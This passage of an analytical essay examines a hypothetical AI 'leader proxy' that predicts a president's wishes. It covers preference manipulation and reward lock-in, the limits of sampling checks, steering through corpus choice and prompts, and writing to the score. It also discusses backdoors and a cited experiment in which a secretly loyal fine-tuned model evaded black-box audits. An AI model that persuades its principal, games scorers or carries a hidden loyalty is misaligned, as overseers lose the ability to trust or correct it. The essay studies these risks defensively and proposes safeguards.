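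Training the system to satisfy Bob's original preferences causes a different problem. If he was already a believer when the engineers recorded his preferences, the system does best by keeping him a believer and drawing him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that regular retraining may not undo it, because once Bob is locked in, he may say he wants to stay as he is. Similarly, a president who had adopted the proxy's position on satellites would approve it at every check.

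Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible targets for a system whose user's preferences can change. Besides Bob's original and current preferences, they considered his final ones and those he would have developed without the system. Every target either allowed influence he might not want or was so cautious that the system often had to do nothing. One of their own proposals permits only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system, which in Bob's case rules out everything except leaving him alone.

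A leader proxy raises the same choice. It could follow the president's preferences as they were when voters elected him, as they are today, or as they would have been without the proxy. The last option would remove the proxy's influence from the target, but nobody can observe those preferences. Following his current preferences is the natural choice, and it is safer if engineers train the proxy only to predict his decisions, because training then doesn't directly reward it for persuading him. But if they try several versions and keep the one he agrees with most often, they may unintentionally select the most persuasive one.

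Presidents have always adopted ideas from their advisers, often for good reasons. But an adviser who argues for satellites presents the idea as her own, and the president can ask why she holds it or consult someone who disagrees. The proxy would present the idea as the president's own, so he would have less reason to question it.

### What a sample of 30 decisions can show

Rozenshtein doesn't say how many decisions "a few" means. Suppose the president reviews 30, chosen at random, and agrees with the proxy on all of them. If the proxy's error rate were *p*, the probability of finding no errors would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is 9.5 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the check can't rule out an error rate of 9.5 percent, or 95,000 wrong decisions in a million.

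| Random decisions checked, with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong decisions per million | President's time, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 | 25 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 hours |

*Upper limits at 95 percent confidence.*

A president who works 60 hours a week would spend more than four weeks on the largest sample, and the result would describe only the period it covered. Aides could build up a large sample gradually, but combining results from different months assumes that the error rate stays the same, and drift would change it. Under that assumption, if he checked 30 decisions a month for a year and found no errors, the 360 results would limit the error rate to about 0.8 percent.

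Random samples are also poor at catching a reversal on one topic. Suppose the president changes his mind about a topic that makes up 2 percent of all decisions. A monthly sample of 30 decisions will include none on that topic 55 percent of the time, and three monthly samples in a row will include none 16 percent of the time. If the reversal affects only half of the decisions on the topic, 1 percent of all decisions will be wrong, and a sample of 30 will have a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them.

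High-stakes decisions are rarer still. If 200 decisions in a million could each lead to deaths or billions of dollars in losses, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them more than 99 percent of the time. The president would mostly review routine matters he had never thought about, so his five-minute answers might depend on how the aide described each case. A disagreement with the proxy therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that it had drifted.

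Small samples are still useful for finding large failures. A proxy that was wrong 30 percent of the time would almost certainly make at least one error in 30 decisions. Rozenshtein's suggestion would catch a proxy that was failing broadly, but not one that was slowly becoming less accurate on a few subjects.

### Remedies and their costs

Aides could make better use of the president's time if they sampled decisions by topic and stakes. If he gives a speech that seems to depart from his old line on gas exports, they could immediately show him five recent export decisions. If the reversal affected half of such decisions on average, the sample would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one affected decision. They could also review every decision above some level of cost or danger. But a targeted sample doesn't give the proxy's overall error rate unless they reweight the results, and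 it depends on someone noticing that he may have changed his mind. Covering 50 subjects equally, with 30 decisions on each, would take 125 hours per round.

Some evidence suggests that fresh data is more useful when the builder chooses it carefully. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four kinds of image to make up at least 8 percent of the output. All four fell short when half of the training data consisted of real images spread evenly across all ten kinds. When the researchers selected the real images to protect those four kinds, all four met the target with real images making up a third of the data. By analogy, an aide with an hour of the president's time should probably spend it on subjects that the proxy handles often and the record covers badly.

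Dated sources let the official see that the proxy is relying on, say, a 2020 order. Poikarayil and colleagues' results suggest also marking superseded statements as inactive before the model reads them. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to manage outdated memories in AI agents, recommends keeping them as history and tracking which other records depend on them. If the president reversed his policy on gas exports, staff would then know to review pipeline guidance based on the old policy. This work is slow, and someone has to judge whether a remark at a rally replaced an order. That person could also deliberately change the president's apparent position.

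To deal with positions that nobody formally withdraws, the software could let each statement expire after two years unless the president or a trusted official renewed it. If the corpus contained 400 distinct positions, about 200 would come up for renewal each year, which at five minutes each is about 17 hours of work. Some old positions are still correct, though, and when they lapse the proxy has to send more cases to humans. Staff might also begin renewing everything without asking, which would give old text a new date and make it look more reliable.

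The government could stop the proxy from learning from itself by excluding text that the proxy drafted. It would need a record of who or what wrote each passage, including passages that staff pasted into other documents. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could make funding for his Presidential Model conditional on keeping its prompts, outputs and logs, and similar logs would help trace which passages the proxy wrote. But if staff draft most new documents with AI, excluding them leaves a corpus of old speeches. Builders could still keep the president's own edits to those drafts. If he crosses out the sentence about satellites, the deletion is good evidence of what he wants, even though a model wrote the rest.

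Mixing in some human decisions may not be enough. *EchoTrace* (2026) studied recommender systems that learn from their own recommendations. Keeping some of the users' real choices generally weakened the systems' biases, but the biases remained observable.

The president should decide each case in the check before he sees the prediction, just as he should when the proxy is tested before use. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how much this can matter. In the study, crowdworkers labelled quotations from community discussions, including conversations about Covid vaccines, with themes such as mistrust or family influence. Some worked unaided, while others first saw a language model's suggested labels. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 when measured against the unaided workers' labels, and 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its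 text suggestions. The model's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the higher score came from a change in the people's labels.

The crowdworkers did not know the material, whereas a president may hold more firmly to his own view on subjects he knows. On obscure subjects, where the proxy would matter most, he is more like the crowdworkers. Blind checks take more of his time because he has to read the memo and make a decision himself instead of approving one. If each took 15 minutes, 2,995 of them would take about 750 hours.

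Blind checks can't detect views that the president took from the proxy months earlier, because he will now reach the same answer on his own. The government could avoid using the proxy on some subjects and compare how his opinions change on those subjects with how they change on others. Officials working on those subjects would lose the proxy's help. The comparison would also be rough, because it would cover only one president and a handful of subjects.

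## Who can steer the proxy

A proxy can drift by accident, but someone who understands how it works could also steer it on purpose. Once officials trust its answers, anyone who can change those answers gains some of the president's authority over those officials. An aide who wants satellite companies to get broadband grants would normally have to argue for this in front of people who disagree. With a proxy, she might only have to choose which documents it relies on.

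### Choosing and weighting the corpus

In the broadband example, three passages gave the satellite memo a score of 60, which was too uncertain for a recommendation. Other rules about what belongs in the corpus would have produced very different scores.

| Rule for the corpus | Passages left | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include everything | Rally promise, order, post | 60 | None |
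| Leave out social media posts | Rally promise, order | 83 | Approve |
| Include only formal directives | Order | 100 | Approve |
| Include only what the president said or posted | Rally promise, post | 0 | Reject |

A builder could defend any of these rules, because every kind of document has weaknesses as evidence. An aide who wanted a particular answer could pick the rule that produced it and still give a respectable reason.

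Changing the weights is harder to notice. If she lowered the type weight for posts from 0.2 to 0.05, the score would rise to 76 and the proxy would recommend approval, but an official who checked the sources would still see all three passages.

A dated list of the documents and weights, naming whoever last changed them, would expose both kinds of steering. Most speeches and orders are already public, so publishing the list would reveal little secret information. A journalist or a rival aide might then notice a missing speech. Auditors could also rerun last month's memos with the old weights to see which recommendations changed. But a government is unlikely to publish the internal memos on which a president ticks an option, and those are some of the best evidence of what he wants.

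### Instructions, questions and suppliers

Builders usually give a language model a system prompt, instructions that it receives before every question and that users don't normally see. A one-sentence instruction to treat doubtful memos as conflicts could have much the same effect as moving the threshold, which raised the number of flags from 1,400 to 3,340 in the earlier example.

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) measured how much instructions matter when language models review scientific papers. They tried five prompts, from a bare request for a review to one that told the model it was a senior expert. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with the closest human reviewer's score was 0.25 on average across the prompts and 0.38 with the best one. They picked the best prompt after seeing the results, which inflates its result. Whoever writes a proxy's instructions could likewise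 try several versions and keep the one whose answers they like.

Whoever designs the form that officials fill in has similar power, because they choose how the question is worded. For the marsh permit, asking about energy policy could produce the opposite answer from asking about farm policy. The phrase "at all" in Justin Fox's question could make nearly any humanities grant count as DEI.

A useful log would therefore record the model's version and settings and the whole input, including the instructions, the question and the retrieved passages, as well as the score. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that routine configuration choices can create or hide statistical effects when researchers use a language model for evaluation.

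The company that trains the model shapes its defaults, which matter most on questions the president's record doesn't cover. If the government rents access, the company can also change the answers by updating the model. Rozenshtein points out that the maker of an openly available model such as Llama can't refuse to let the government use it. The maker also can't alter a copy the government already holds, though that copy keeps the defaults it had at release.

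A supplier can bias a proxy's answers without intending to. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that screening models prefer text from particular AI systems, regardless of the candidate's quality, and that these preferences shift as companies update their models. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that models screening job candidates marked down those who voiced scepticism about AI and often treated language about human oversight as less relevant. A proxy with the same bias would give a lower score to a memo proposing that humans check the proxy more often. Independent testers could look for this bias by submitting pairs of memos that differ only in whether they include that proposal.

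### Writing to the score

Officials without access to the corpus or the instructions can still influence the result through the wording of their drafts. Suppose an official writing the satellite memo needs a score above 75. She drops the title "Letting satellite companies compete" and borrows the language of the president's order about funding the cheapest technology that is fast enough. The score rises, but the policy is the same. Soon her colleagues are sharing a list of phrases that score well, and a high score mainly shows that the writer has seen the list.

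Researchers have measured something similar in peer review. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the full text of a scientific paper and an AI review of it, then asked for a rewrite. Scores from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average, and the rewritten papers became more alike. Hatzel and colleagues ran a longer version, with up to ten rounds of review and editing, and raised the overall scores of 36 percent of 984 papers. The same model reviewed and edited the papers, which probably made the task easier, but officials who could query the real proxy would have that advantage too.

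Some of these gains may have been deserved. Hatzel and colleagues object that Baumann's team did not restrict the rewriting to cosmetic changes and may have encouraged larger ones. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) also criticises earlier work for not separating content from presentation, and reports that authors can game AI reviewers by revising only the presentation.

Officials will also differ in how well they can steer the proxy. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes a theoretical result by Frankel and Kartik in which the best weight to put on a piece of evidence shrinks towards zero as people vary more in their ability to manipulate it. A proposal from an agency with a practised memo writer would win approval when an equally good one from a small field office would not. The same paper cites work in which a fairly modest extra assessment makes screening useful again. For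 memos, that could be a ten-minute conversation between the author and a reviewer who hasn't seen the score.

A log of every draft would make the practice visible. If an official submitted 12 versions with the same budget table and the score climbed from 60 to 78, a reviewer could see that only the wording had changed.

### Optimising an imperfect measure

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof that no non-trivial proxy measure can be guaranteed safe from this kind of exploitation, whatever the true goal.

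Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large model as the judge and trained smaller preference models to predict which of two answers it would choose. They then generated many answers, picked the one that a smaller model scored highest, and checked the judge's score for it. As they picked from more answers, the judge's score first rose and then fell. The formula that fitted the results was

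R = d(α − βd)

where R is the improvement in the judge's score. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally produce. For the best of n answers, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the preference model, and R peaks when d is α/2β.

With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, picking the best of ten answers gives an improvement of 0.83. The improvement peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 by 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the result for 60,000.

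An official who tries ten drafts is therefore well short of the point where selection made things worse in this example. But those answers differed in substance, whereas her drafts differ only in wording. Gao and colleagues describe a simple case in which the score equals true quality plus random error. The share of any gain in score that is real is then

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the error)

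If ten drafts propose the same policy, the president's opinion of the policy is the same for all of them, so none of the variation in their scores reflects that opinion. Suppose wording alone makes the scores vary around an average of 60, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten drafts will score about 75 on average, just enough for approval. A limit of three drafts would lower the average best score to about 68.

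More data on the leader's choices helps, but he would have to supply a lot of it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A president who made ten comparisons a week would need almost four years to reach that number. The models were small and old by current standards, so newer ones might need fewer comparisons.

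Later work addresses how much selection a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an approximate upper limit on the true improvement:

σ√(2 min{K, ln(pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among the possible answers, K is the distance d² introduced earlier, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a question. Once K exceeds ln(pM), further selection can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the preference model's errors. The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted pattern explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in results.

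The limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting more from a single person raises it slowly. If every comparison were relevant, going from 520 to 5,200 would raise the limit by only about 17 percent. The theory assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about another, which is too pessimistic for a president with consistent views. Both teams also used a model as the judge, whereas a president might change his standards if he noticed the same phrases in every memo.

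### What a successor inherits

A new government could steer a system that its predecessor built in good faith. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models this risk mathematically. He considers AI systems that check whether official actions comply with law and procedure, rather than systems that predict a leader's wishes. Agencies make the output of such a system defensible by turning it into fixed thresholds, standard reasons and permanent records. This produces a stable boundary, which he calls the "alignment surface", between actions that pass and actions that get flagged.

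In his model, laws and long-term investment first set the safeguards. Institutions under pressure to save money then choose how widely to use AI review and how far to standardise it. Finally, a democratic or autocratic successor takes over. Some actions are clearly legal or clearly illegal, but the law leaves others open to dispute. An autocrat can break the law openly, or search the disputed actions for ones that pass review but still weaken the checks on him.

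Suppose each draft independently has a 1 percent chance of passing, doing real damage and surviving a challenge. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 39 percent for 50 drafts in one office, and 99 percent for 50 drafts in each of ten offices. In a traditional bureaucracy, an autocrat would have to persuade many officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist.

Peterson simplifies this search into a formula for the probability that the autocrat succeeds without openly breaking the rules:

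probability = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs))

We can treat the scale of AI review (x) and its standardisation (s) as running from 0 to 1. μ₀ is the risk without the system, and η reflects how easily insiders can exploit the system. With invented values of 0.1 for μ₀ and 2 for η, a small, loosely standardised system (x = 0.2, s = 0.3) gives a probability of 20 percent, while a large, highly standardised one (x = 0.6, s = 0.8) gives 65 percent.

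Standardisation also deters open abuse, because overseers can spot departures from the rules more easily. Peterson assumes that this benefit shrinks as standardisation increases, so beyond some point further standardisation can raise the total risk. He also argues that a later democratic government may repair only part of what it inherits, because rebuilding a large system is expensive.

The model contains no data, and its main result depends on the assumption that a standardised review is easier for insiders to learn. One objection is that clearer rules leave less room for dispute, and Peterson accepts that the danger from further standardisation can disappear if the disputed area shrinks fast enough. His theory makes the testable prediction that, after a change of government, disputed actions will clear review more often where AI review is widespread and reusable, especially if officials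 can quickly revise and resubmit them.

His remedies are meant to keep the records that help overseers while making it harder for insiders to learn the boundary. They include limiting how many versions an official can submit, separating the people who review actions from those who carry them out, and speeding up appeals so that harmful actions don't last.

A leader proxy would be even easier to take over. A new president could replace the old corpus with his own speeches, and every office would already be sending its memos through the system. His staff could also use the proxy to draft policies he would like and then run them through a separate legal check, which is the search Peterson describes.

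### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve its official user but favours someone else, such as a faction or the company that supplied it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) distinguish this from AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders. They warn that either could help a small group seize power. A leader proxy is openly loyal by design, but it could also have a hidden loyalty. For example, it might represent the leader accurately on almost everything but score memos slightly higher if they would send contracts to its supplier.

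The coup scenario assumes AI more capable than today's, but researchers have demonstrated one part of it, the backdoor. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes backdoors, which make a model behave differently only when a particular trigger is present, from systematic ideological bias and from more sophisticated secret loyalties. It describes backdoors as already technically feasible and cites research suggesting that larger models are easier to backdoor. Ordinary testing is more likely to catch a general bias than a backdoor, which can stay inactive until the model is in use.

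*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to be secretly loyal to a specific politician. The model was trained to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as sabotage, if they seemed to hold extreme views that would benefit the politician when acted on. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. As the title indicates, the loyalty went undetected in audits where testers see only a model's inputs and outputs.

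The experiment shows what someone with access to a model's training can do, but not that any supplier has done this to a government. A model that pursues a faction's interests for months, adjusting its plans along the way, is also still hypothetical.

Testers could give the model pairs of procurement memos that differ only in the name of the winning company. This would catch a simple preference for one company, but probably not a preference that depended on an unusual trigger. If the trigger occurred in one memo in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 memos would have only about a 10 percent chance of including it. Testers would do better if they could also examine the model's weights and its fine-tuning examples.

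Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Two suppliers are unlikely to install the same hidden loyalty, so if their models disagreed about a contract, someone should investigate. Agreement would prove less, because models from different companies can share leanings. In Baumann and colleagues' study of peer review, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores.

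### What secrecy would prevent

These checks all depend on someone outside the group running the proxy being able to see how it works. Rozenshtein warns that officials could use national security classification to exempt government AI from requirements for explanation and auditing. He borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for a system that even its designers can't fully explain, used by an agency that can't discuss it publicly. If the corpus and logs were secret, journalists couldn't notice that a speech was missing, and outside researchers couldn't rerun old memos or test for a preference between companies.

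Even unclassified logs could be hard to obtain. DiNapoli thinks some of the training data, inputs and outputs of a model advising the president may count as presidential records, which the law requires the White House to preserve. But he notes that a president's exchanges with AI raise questions of executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain communications confidential. A preserved log would be of little use to Congress during a dispute if the White House could withhold it until the dispute was over.

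Some secrecy would be reasonable, because a public copy of the proxy would let lobbyists test drafts against it in private. A government could publish the list of documents and the standing instructions while limiting how often anyone could query the model. Inspectors with security clearances could run unlimited tests and read the complete logs. The inspectors would need to work for someone other than the aides who choose the documents, since those aides have the most opportunity to steer the proxy.

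## Who answers for a decision the proxy made

Inspectors with complete logs could work out why a proxy gave a particular answer. Someone who loses a grant as a result also needs to know whose decision it was, because that determines whom she can challenge and who can change the decision.

### A refused grant

Suppose a dairy farmer applies for $40,000 towards a covered manure tank. Congress has told the agriculture department to rank applications by how much pollution the projects would keep out of streams. There is money for 20, and hers should come sixth. But she mentions on the form that the cover also traps methane, and the proxy matches this line to a speech in which the president attacked climate subsidies. The proxy scores the application 18 out of 100, and a programme officer sends her a letter refusing it because it doesn't fit the administration's priorities.

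The farmer phones the officer, who says the system flagged the application, she handles 60 files a day, and she would have had to justify an override to her supervisor. The supervisor says the score is only advisory, so the officer made the decision. The department's lawyers point to the White House, which told every agency to use the proxy. The contractor that runs the proxy says the proxy predicts the president's views and has never refused anyone a grant. A White House spokesman says the president has never heard of the farmer and gave no order about her.

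All of these statements could be true. Mark Bovens calls this difficulty the problem of many hands. In *The Chancellor Trap*, an account of how AI could shift power inside governments, Niu (2026) cites Bovens's term and argues that AI turns the problem into one of many layers.

A proxy also lets the leader take credit for a result without taking responsibility for the decisions behind it. He can tell a rally that his administration stopped 9,000 wasteful grants. When a newspaper prints the farmer's story, he can say that he would have approved her grant, and he may well mean it. If human subordinates had refused the grant on his behalf, an investigator could look for the call or memo that passed on his wishes. No such call or memo exists here, because the software inferred his wishes from a speech about something else.

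Officials pointed at one another in the humanities grants case too, and the government's lawyers even tried to blame ChatGPT.

An American court would first ask which official Congress gave the power to make the decision. In the farmer's case that is probably the secretary of agriculture, so she can sue the department. She can't get damages from the president, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that presidents are immune from such claims over their official acts. In 2024 it added some immunity from prosecution, which is absolute for their core constitutional powers. The president, whose supposed preference decided her case, is therefore the hardest person to reach in court, and he answers mainly to Congress and the voters.

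### Powers a president has to use himself

Some powers belong to the president alone. In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, advised that an aide could put the president's signature on a bill with an autopen, a machine that reproduces signatures. But the president must already have decided to approve the bill, and the office stressed that he could not delegate that decision.

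The office relied on a common-law rule that one person may sign for another if properly authorized. Government lawyers had applied this rule to officials since 1824, when Attorney General William Wirt let a sick treasury secretary sign with a stamp. Wirt assumed that the secretary could still see what was happening, so that nobody could swap one paper for another. In 1917 another opinion allowed a commissioner's engraved signature on farm loan bonds if the circumstances made it his own "conscious and deliberate act".

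A 1926 memorandum by Alfred Wheat, a Justice Department lawyer, comes closest to explaining why a prediction isn't a decision. Wheat considered whether postmasters' commissions could carry a printed copy of the president's signature. Commissions were issued after the Senate had consented to the appointment, when anyone would have predicted that the president would go through with it. Wheat still required the president to direct that each commission be issued to a named person, because the president could change his mind even after the Senate consented. Wheat wanted the record to show that the appointee was the president's choice. By this reasoning, even a nearly certain prediction that the president would appoint someone would not count as an appointment.

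In 1855 Attorney General Caleb Cushing compared approving a bill to a senator's vote. No clerk would record an absent senator's vote for her, even if her party made it easy to predict. She might change her mind on the floor. Even if she wouldn't, she has to cast the vote herself, and her constituents can hold her responsible for it.

The Justice Department's *Presidential Succession and Delegation in Case of Disability*, from 1981, lists approving and returning bills among the powers a president can't delegate. Government lawyers have taken the same view of appointments, and lawyers generally treat pardons the same way. The opinion also discusses what happens when a president is temporarily unable to serve. Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, the vice president takes over his powers and makes her own decisions, without having to work out what he would have chosen, as the relative of an unconscious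 patient must.

A president can still read a proxy's prediction before he signs a bill, just as he might read an aide's memo. A federal court wrote in 1964 that, whatever help a president has, "the ultimate decision must be his".

A president can also approve decisions in batches. In 1954 the Office of Legal Counsel suggested that the president sign one memorandum listing new marshals by name, after which a machine could sign each commission. A president could do the same with a list of the proxy's recommendations, and the decisions would legally be his even if he had only skimmed the list. The law therefore offers little protection against a president who approves whatever the proxy recommends. A standing order to sign everything that scores above 95 is different, because he wouldn't know what he was approving. I think the older opinions rule out such an order for powers he can't delegate,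 though the question had not arisen when they were written.

### Powers that officials can pass on

Section 301 of title 3 of the United States Code lets a president delegate functions that the law gives him, but only to the head of a department or agency, or to another official whose appointment needs Senate consent. He must delegate in writing and publish the delegation, and he stays responsible for what the official does. A language model can't receive power this way, but a cabinet secretary could receive it and then consult a proxy.

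A 1969 Office of Legal Counsel opinion on extradition warrants shows how officials should label such decisions. The office advised that the secretary of state could sign warrants for the president once the president had approved them. The president could also delegate the decision itself, but then the warrant would have to show that the secretary had issued it. By the same logic, a letter to the farmer shouldn't attribute the refusal to the president if he knew nothing about it.

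When Congress gives a power to an agency head, courts normally presume that she may pass it to her subordinates, which is called subdelegation. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to extend this presumption to outsiders, partly because delegating to them makes it less clear who is accountable. Outsiders may still gather facts or give advice. If the programme officer used a contractor's proxy only for advice, that would probably be lawful on this point. If the department automatically refused applications based on the proxy's score, the farmer could argue that it had given its decision to an outsider.

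The government could reasonably reply that it owns the software, and that agencies have long used formulas to decide simple cases. But an agency that adopts a formula has chosen the criteria itself, and an applicant can usually find out what they are. A proxy's criteria could change overnight because of something the president posted.

Lawyers disagree about whether a president may personally make a decision that a statute assigns to an agency head. But even if he may order the secretary to refuse the farmer's grant, he has to give the order. The proxy's output is only a forecast of what he would order, so it can't bind the secretary.

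The Supreme Court held in 1936, in a case about the secretary of agriculture, that the person who decides must hear the evidence, although subordinates may sift and summarise it. When the dispute came back in 1941, the court said that judges should not question the secretary about how he had reached his decision. A farmer affected by such a decision is entitled to have the official consider her case, but she may struggle to prove that he didn't.

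### The Biden autopen dispute

Americans have recently been arguing about what proves that a president made a decision personally. According to CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*, Trump ordered an investigation in June 2025 into whether Joe Biden's aides had used an autopen to conceal his cognitive decline. Biden replied that he had made the decisions himself.

*Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) announced the findings of the House Oversight Committee's 14 depositions and interviews with Biden's aides. According to the Washington Examiner's *Biden staffers exercised presidential powers without authorization, House GOP Oversight report finds*, the Republican-led committee found that 32 of 51 clemency warrants carried digital copies of Biden's signature with no record from the time linking him to the decisions. The committee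 considered autopen actions void unless there was evidence that Biden had taken them. But PBS's *House Republicans unveil Biden autopen report but offer little new information* noted that the report gave no concrete example of a policy enacted without his knowledge.

The committee thus required proof that Biden had decided, whereas courts normally presume that officials acted properly until a challenger shows otherwise. Jonathan Turley, a law professor quoted in Fox News' *DOJ signals it's still digging into Biden autopen use*, thought challenges to the pardons had almost no chance because courts "will not presume a dead-hand conspiracy". A missing record might mean that aides acted alone, or that Biden decided in a meeting and nobody took notes. Wheat would have wanted better records, but a decision without a record isn't necessarily void.

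In November 2025 Trump announced that he had terminated the actions Biden signed by autopen. The House Oversight Committee's chairman, James Comer, welcomed the announcement (*Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump’s Termination of Biden Executive Actions*, 2025). A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders regardless of how the predecessor signed them. The usual view is that he can't revoke a valid pardon, so proof of who made the decision matters most for clemency.

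Reports conflict on whether the criminal investigation into Biden's autopen use has ended. In March 2026 a source told CBS News that prosecutors had closed it because they couldn't find a legal basis for going further. *Justice Department autopen investigation isn't over yet, official says* (Rabinowitz and Reid, 2026) reported that prosecutors were still examining whether aides had gone beyond what Biden authorised. A senior official quoted in Fox News' *DOJ continues Biden autopen probe* accepted that presidents may use an autopen and said the issue was whether Biden had personally approved each name on the clemency lists.

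Biden told The New York Times in July 2025 that, for the large groups, he approved the criteria and not every name. If that is enough, a president might try to approve a proxy's predictions in the same way. But officials can check a prisoner's file for a criterion such as having served ten years for a nonviolent drug offence, whereas an instruction to release whoever the president would release gives them nothing to check except the proxy. Even without a proxy, Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct grants that had bypassed the Office of the Pardon Attorney, according to internal emails reported in *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026).

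In Biden's case, aides can at least testify about a meeting. If a proxy had produced the list and an aide had sent it straight to the autopen, a complete log would have proved that the president didn't decide.

### DiNapoli's questions about judgment, records and privilege

DiNapoli raises the harder case of a president who sees every decision but always defers to an AI system. He asks whether the Constitution, or the president's oath to execute the office faithfully, requires independent judgment, but leaves the question open. A court would find such a duty hard to enforce, because presidents also defer to aides and nobody can easily measure how much thought a president gave a decision before signing it.

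He also asks whether AI agents that effectively replaced cabinet members would be "Officers of the United States", whose appointment must follow constitutional rules, and whether a president who relied on a "virtual advisory committee" would have to comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a law on outside groups that advise the government. A model can't take an oath or answer a senator's questions. I suspect courts would treat it as a tool and look for the officer who used it.

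DiNapoli points out that the Presidential Records Act may cover some of the logs of a model that advises the president. But when an agriculture official consults a proxy, her question and its answer are more likely to be agency records, which the public can request right away. The public generally can't request presidential records until five years after the president leaves office. A White House that wanted to delay disclosure could run the proxy itself and claim that all the logs were presidential records.

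Executive privilege could delay disclosure further. The senior official who spoke to Fox News said that privilege makes autopen cases difficult too. The White House would have a fairly strong case for withholding internal memos in the proxy's corpus, because privilege exists partly to protect candid advice. Its case for withholding the score of 18 on the farmer's application is weaker. To call the score a presidential communication, the White House would have to argue that the president communicated with a programme officer without knowing it. That argument would also undermine his claim that he had nothing to do with the refusal.

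### German and EU rules

German law addresses automated decisions more directly. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgment. A computer might calculate a fixed fee, for example. This rule leaves almost nothing for a leader proxy to decide, because the chancellor's preferences matter only where the law leaves a choice, and a human has to make that choice.

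An authority could avoid the German restriction by having an official click "refuse" after each score. European Union data protection law partly addresses this. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to give someone a loan.

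If the farmer lived in the EU, she could argue that the score of 18 was the real decision, even though an officer signed the letter. The argument might still fail, because a national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Her case would also depend on how strongly the officer relied on the score, so the court would need evidence about what human reviewers actually do.

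### When human reviewers correct errors

The classic evidence for automation bias comes from a flight simulation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a set of instruments and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded to 97 percent of the same events.

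Results from public administration are more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using a prediction that other evidence contradicted. The experimenters told some that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

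This is good evidence that people don't defer more to algorithms than to experts, but they could still defer too much to both. In the second experiment, participants also followed the advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't do this. They took part shortly after a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's treatment of families who claimed childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

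Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) similarly found in *"Just Like I Thought"*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, that Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Adding explanations didn't increase their trust. A programme officer who dislikes climate subsidies might likewise accept the flag on the farmer's application, while a colleague who likes them would write the override. The outcome would then depend partly on the official's own politics, an influence the proxy is supposed to remove.

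The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault made the hotline's software show some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had their own evidence of the risk, because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records.

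Giving a person a score doesn't always improve their decisions, though. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Wisconsin in which a judge received risk assessments in only some cases. The assessments did not measurably improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions.

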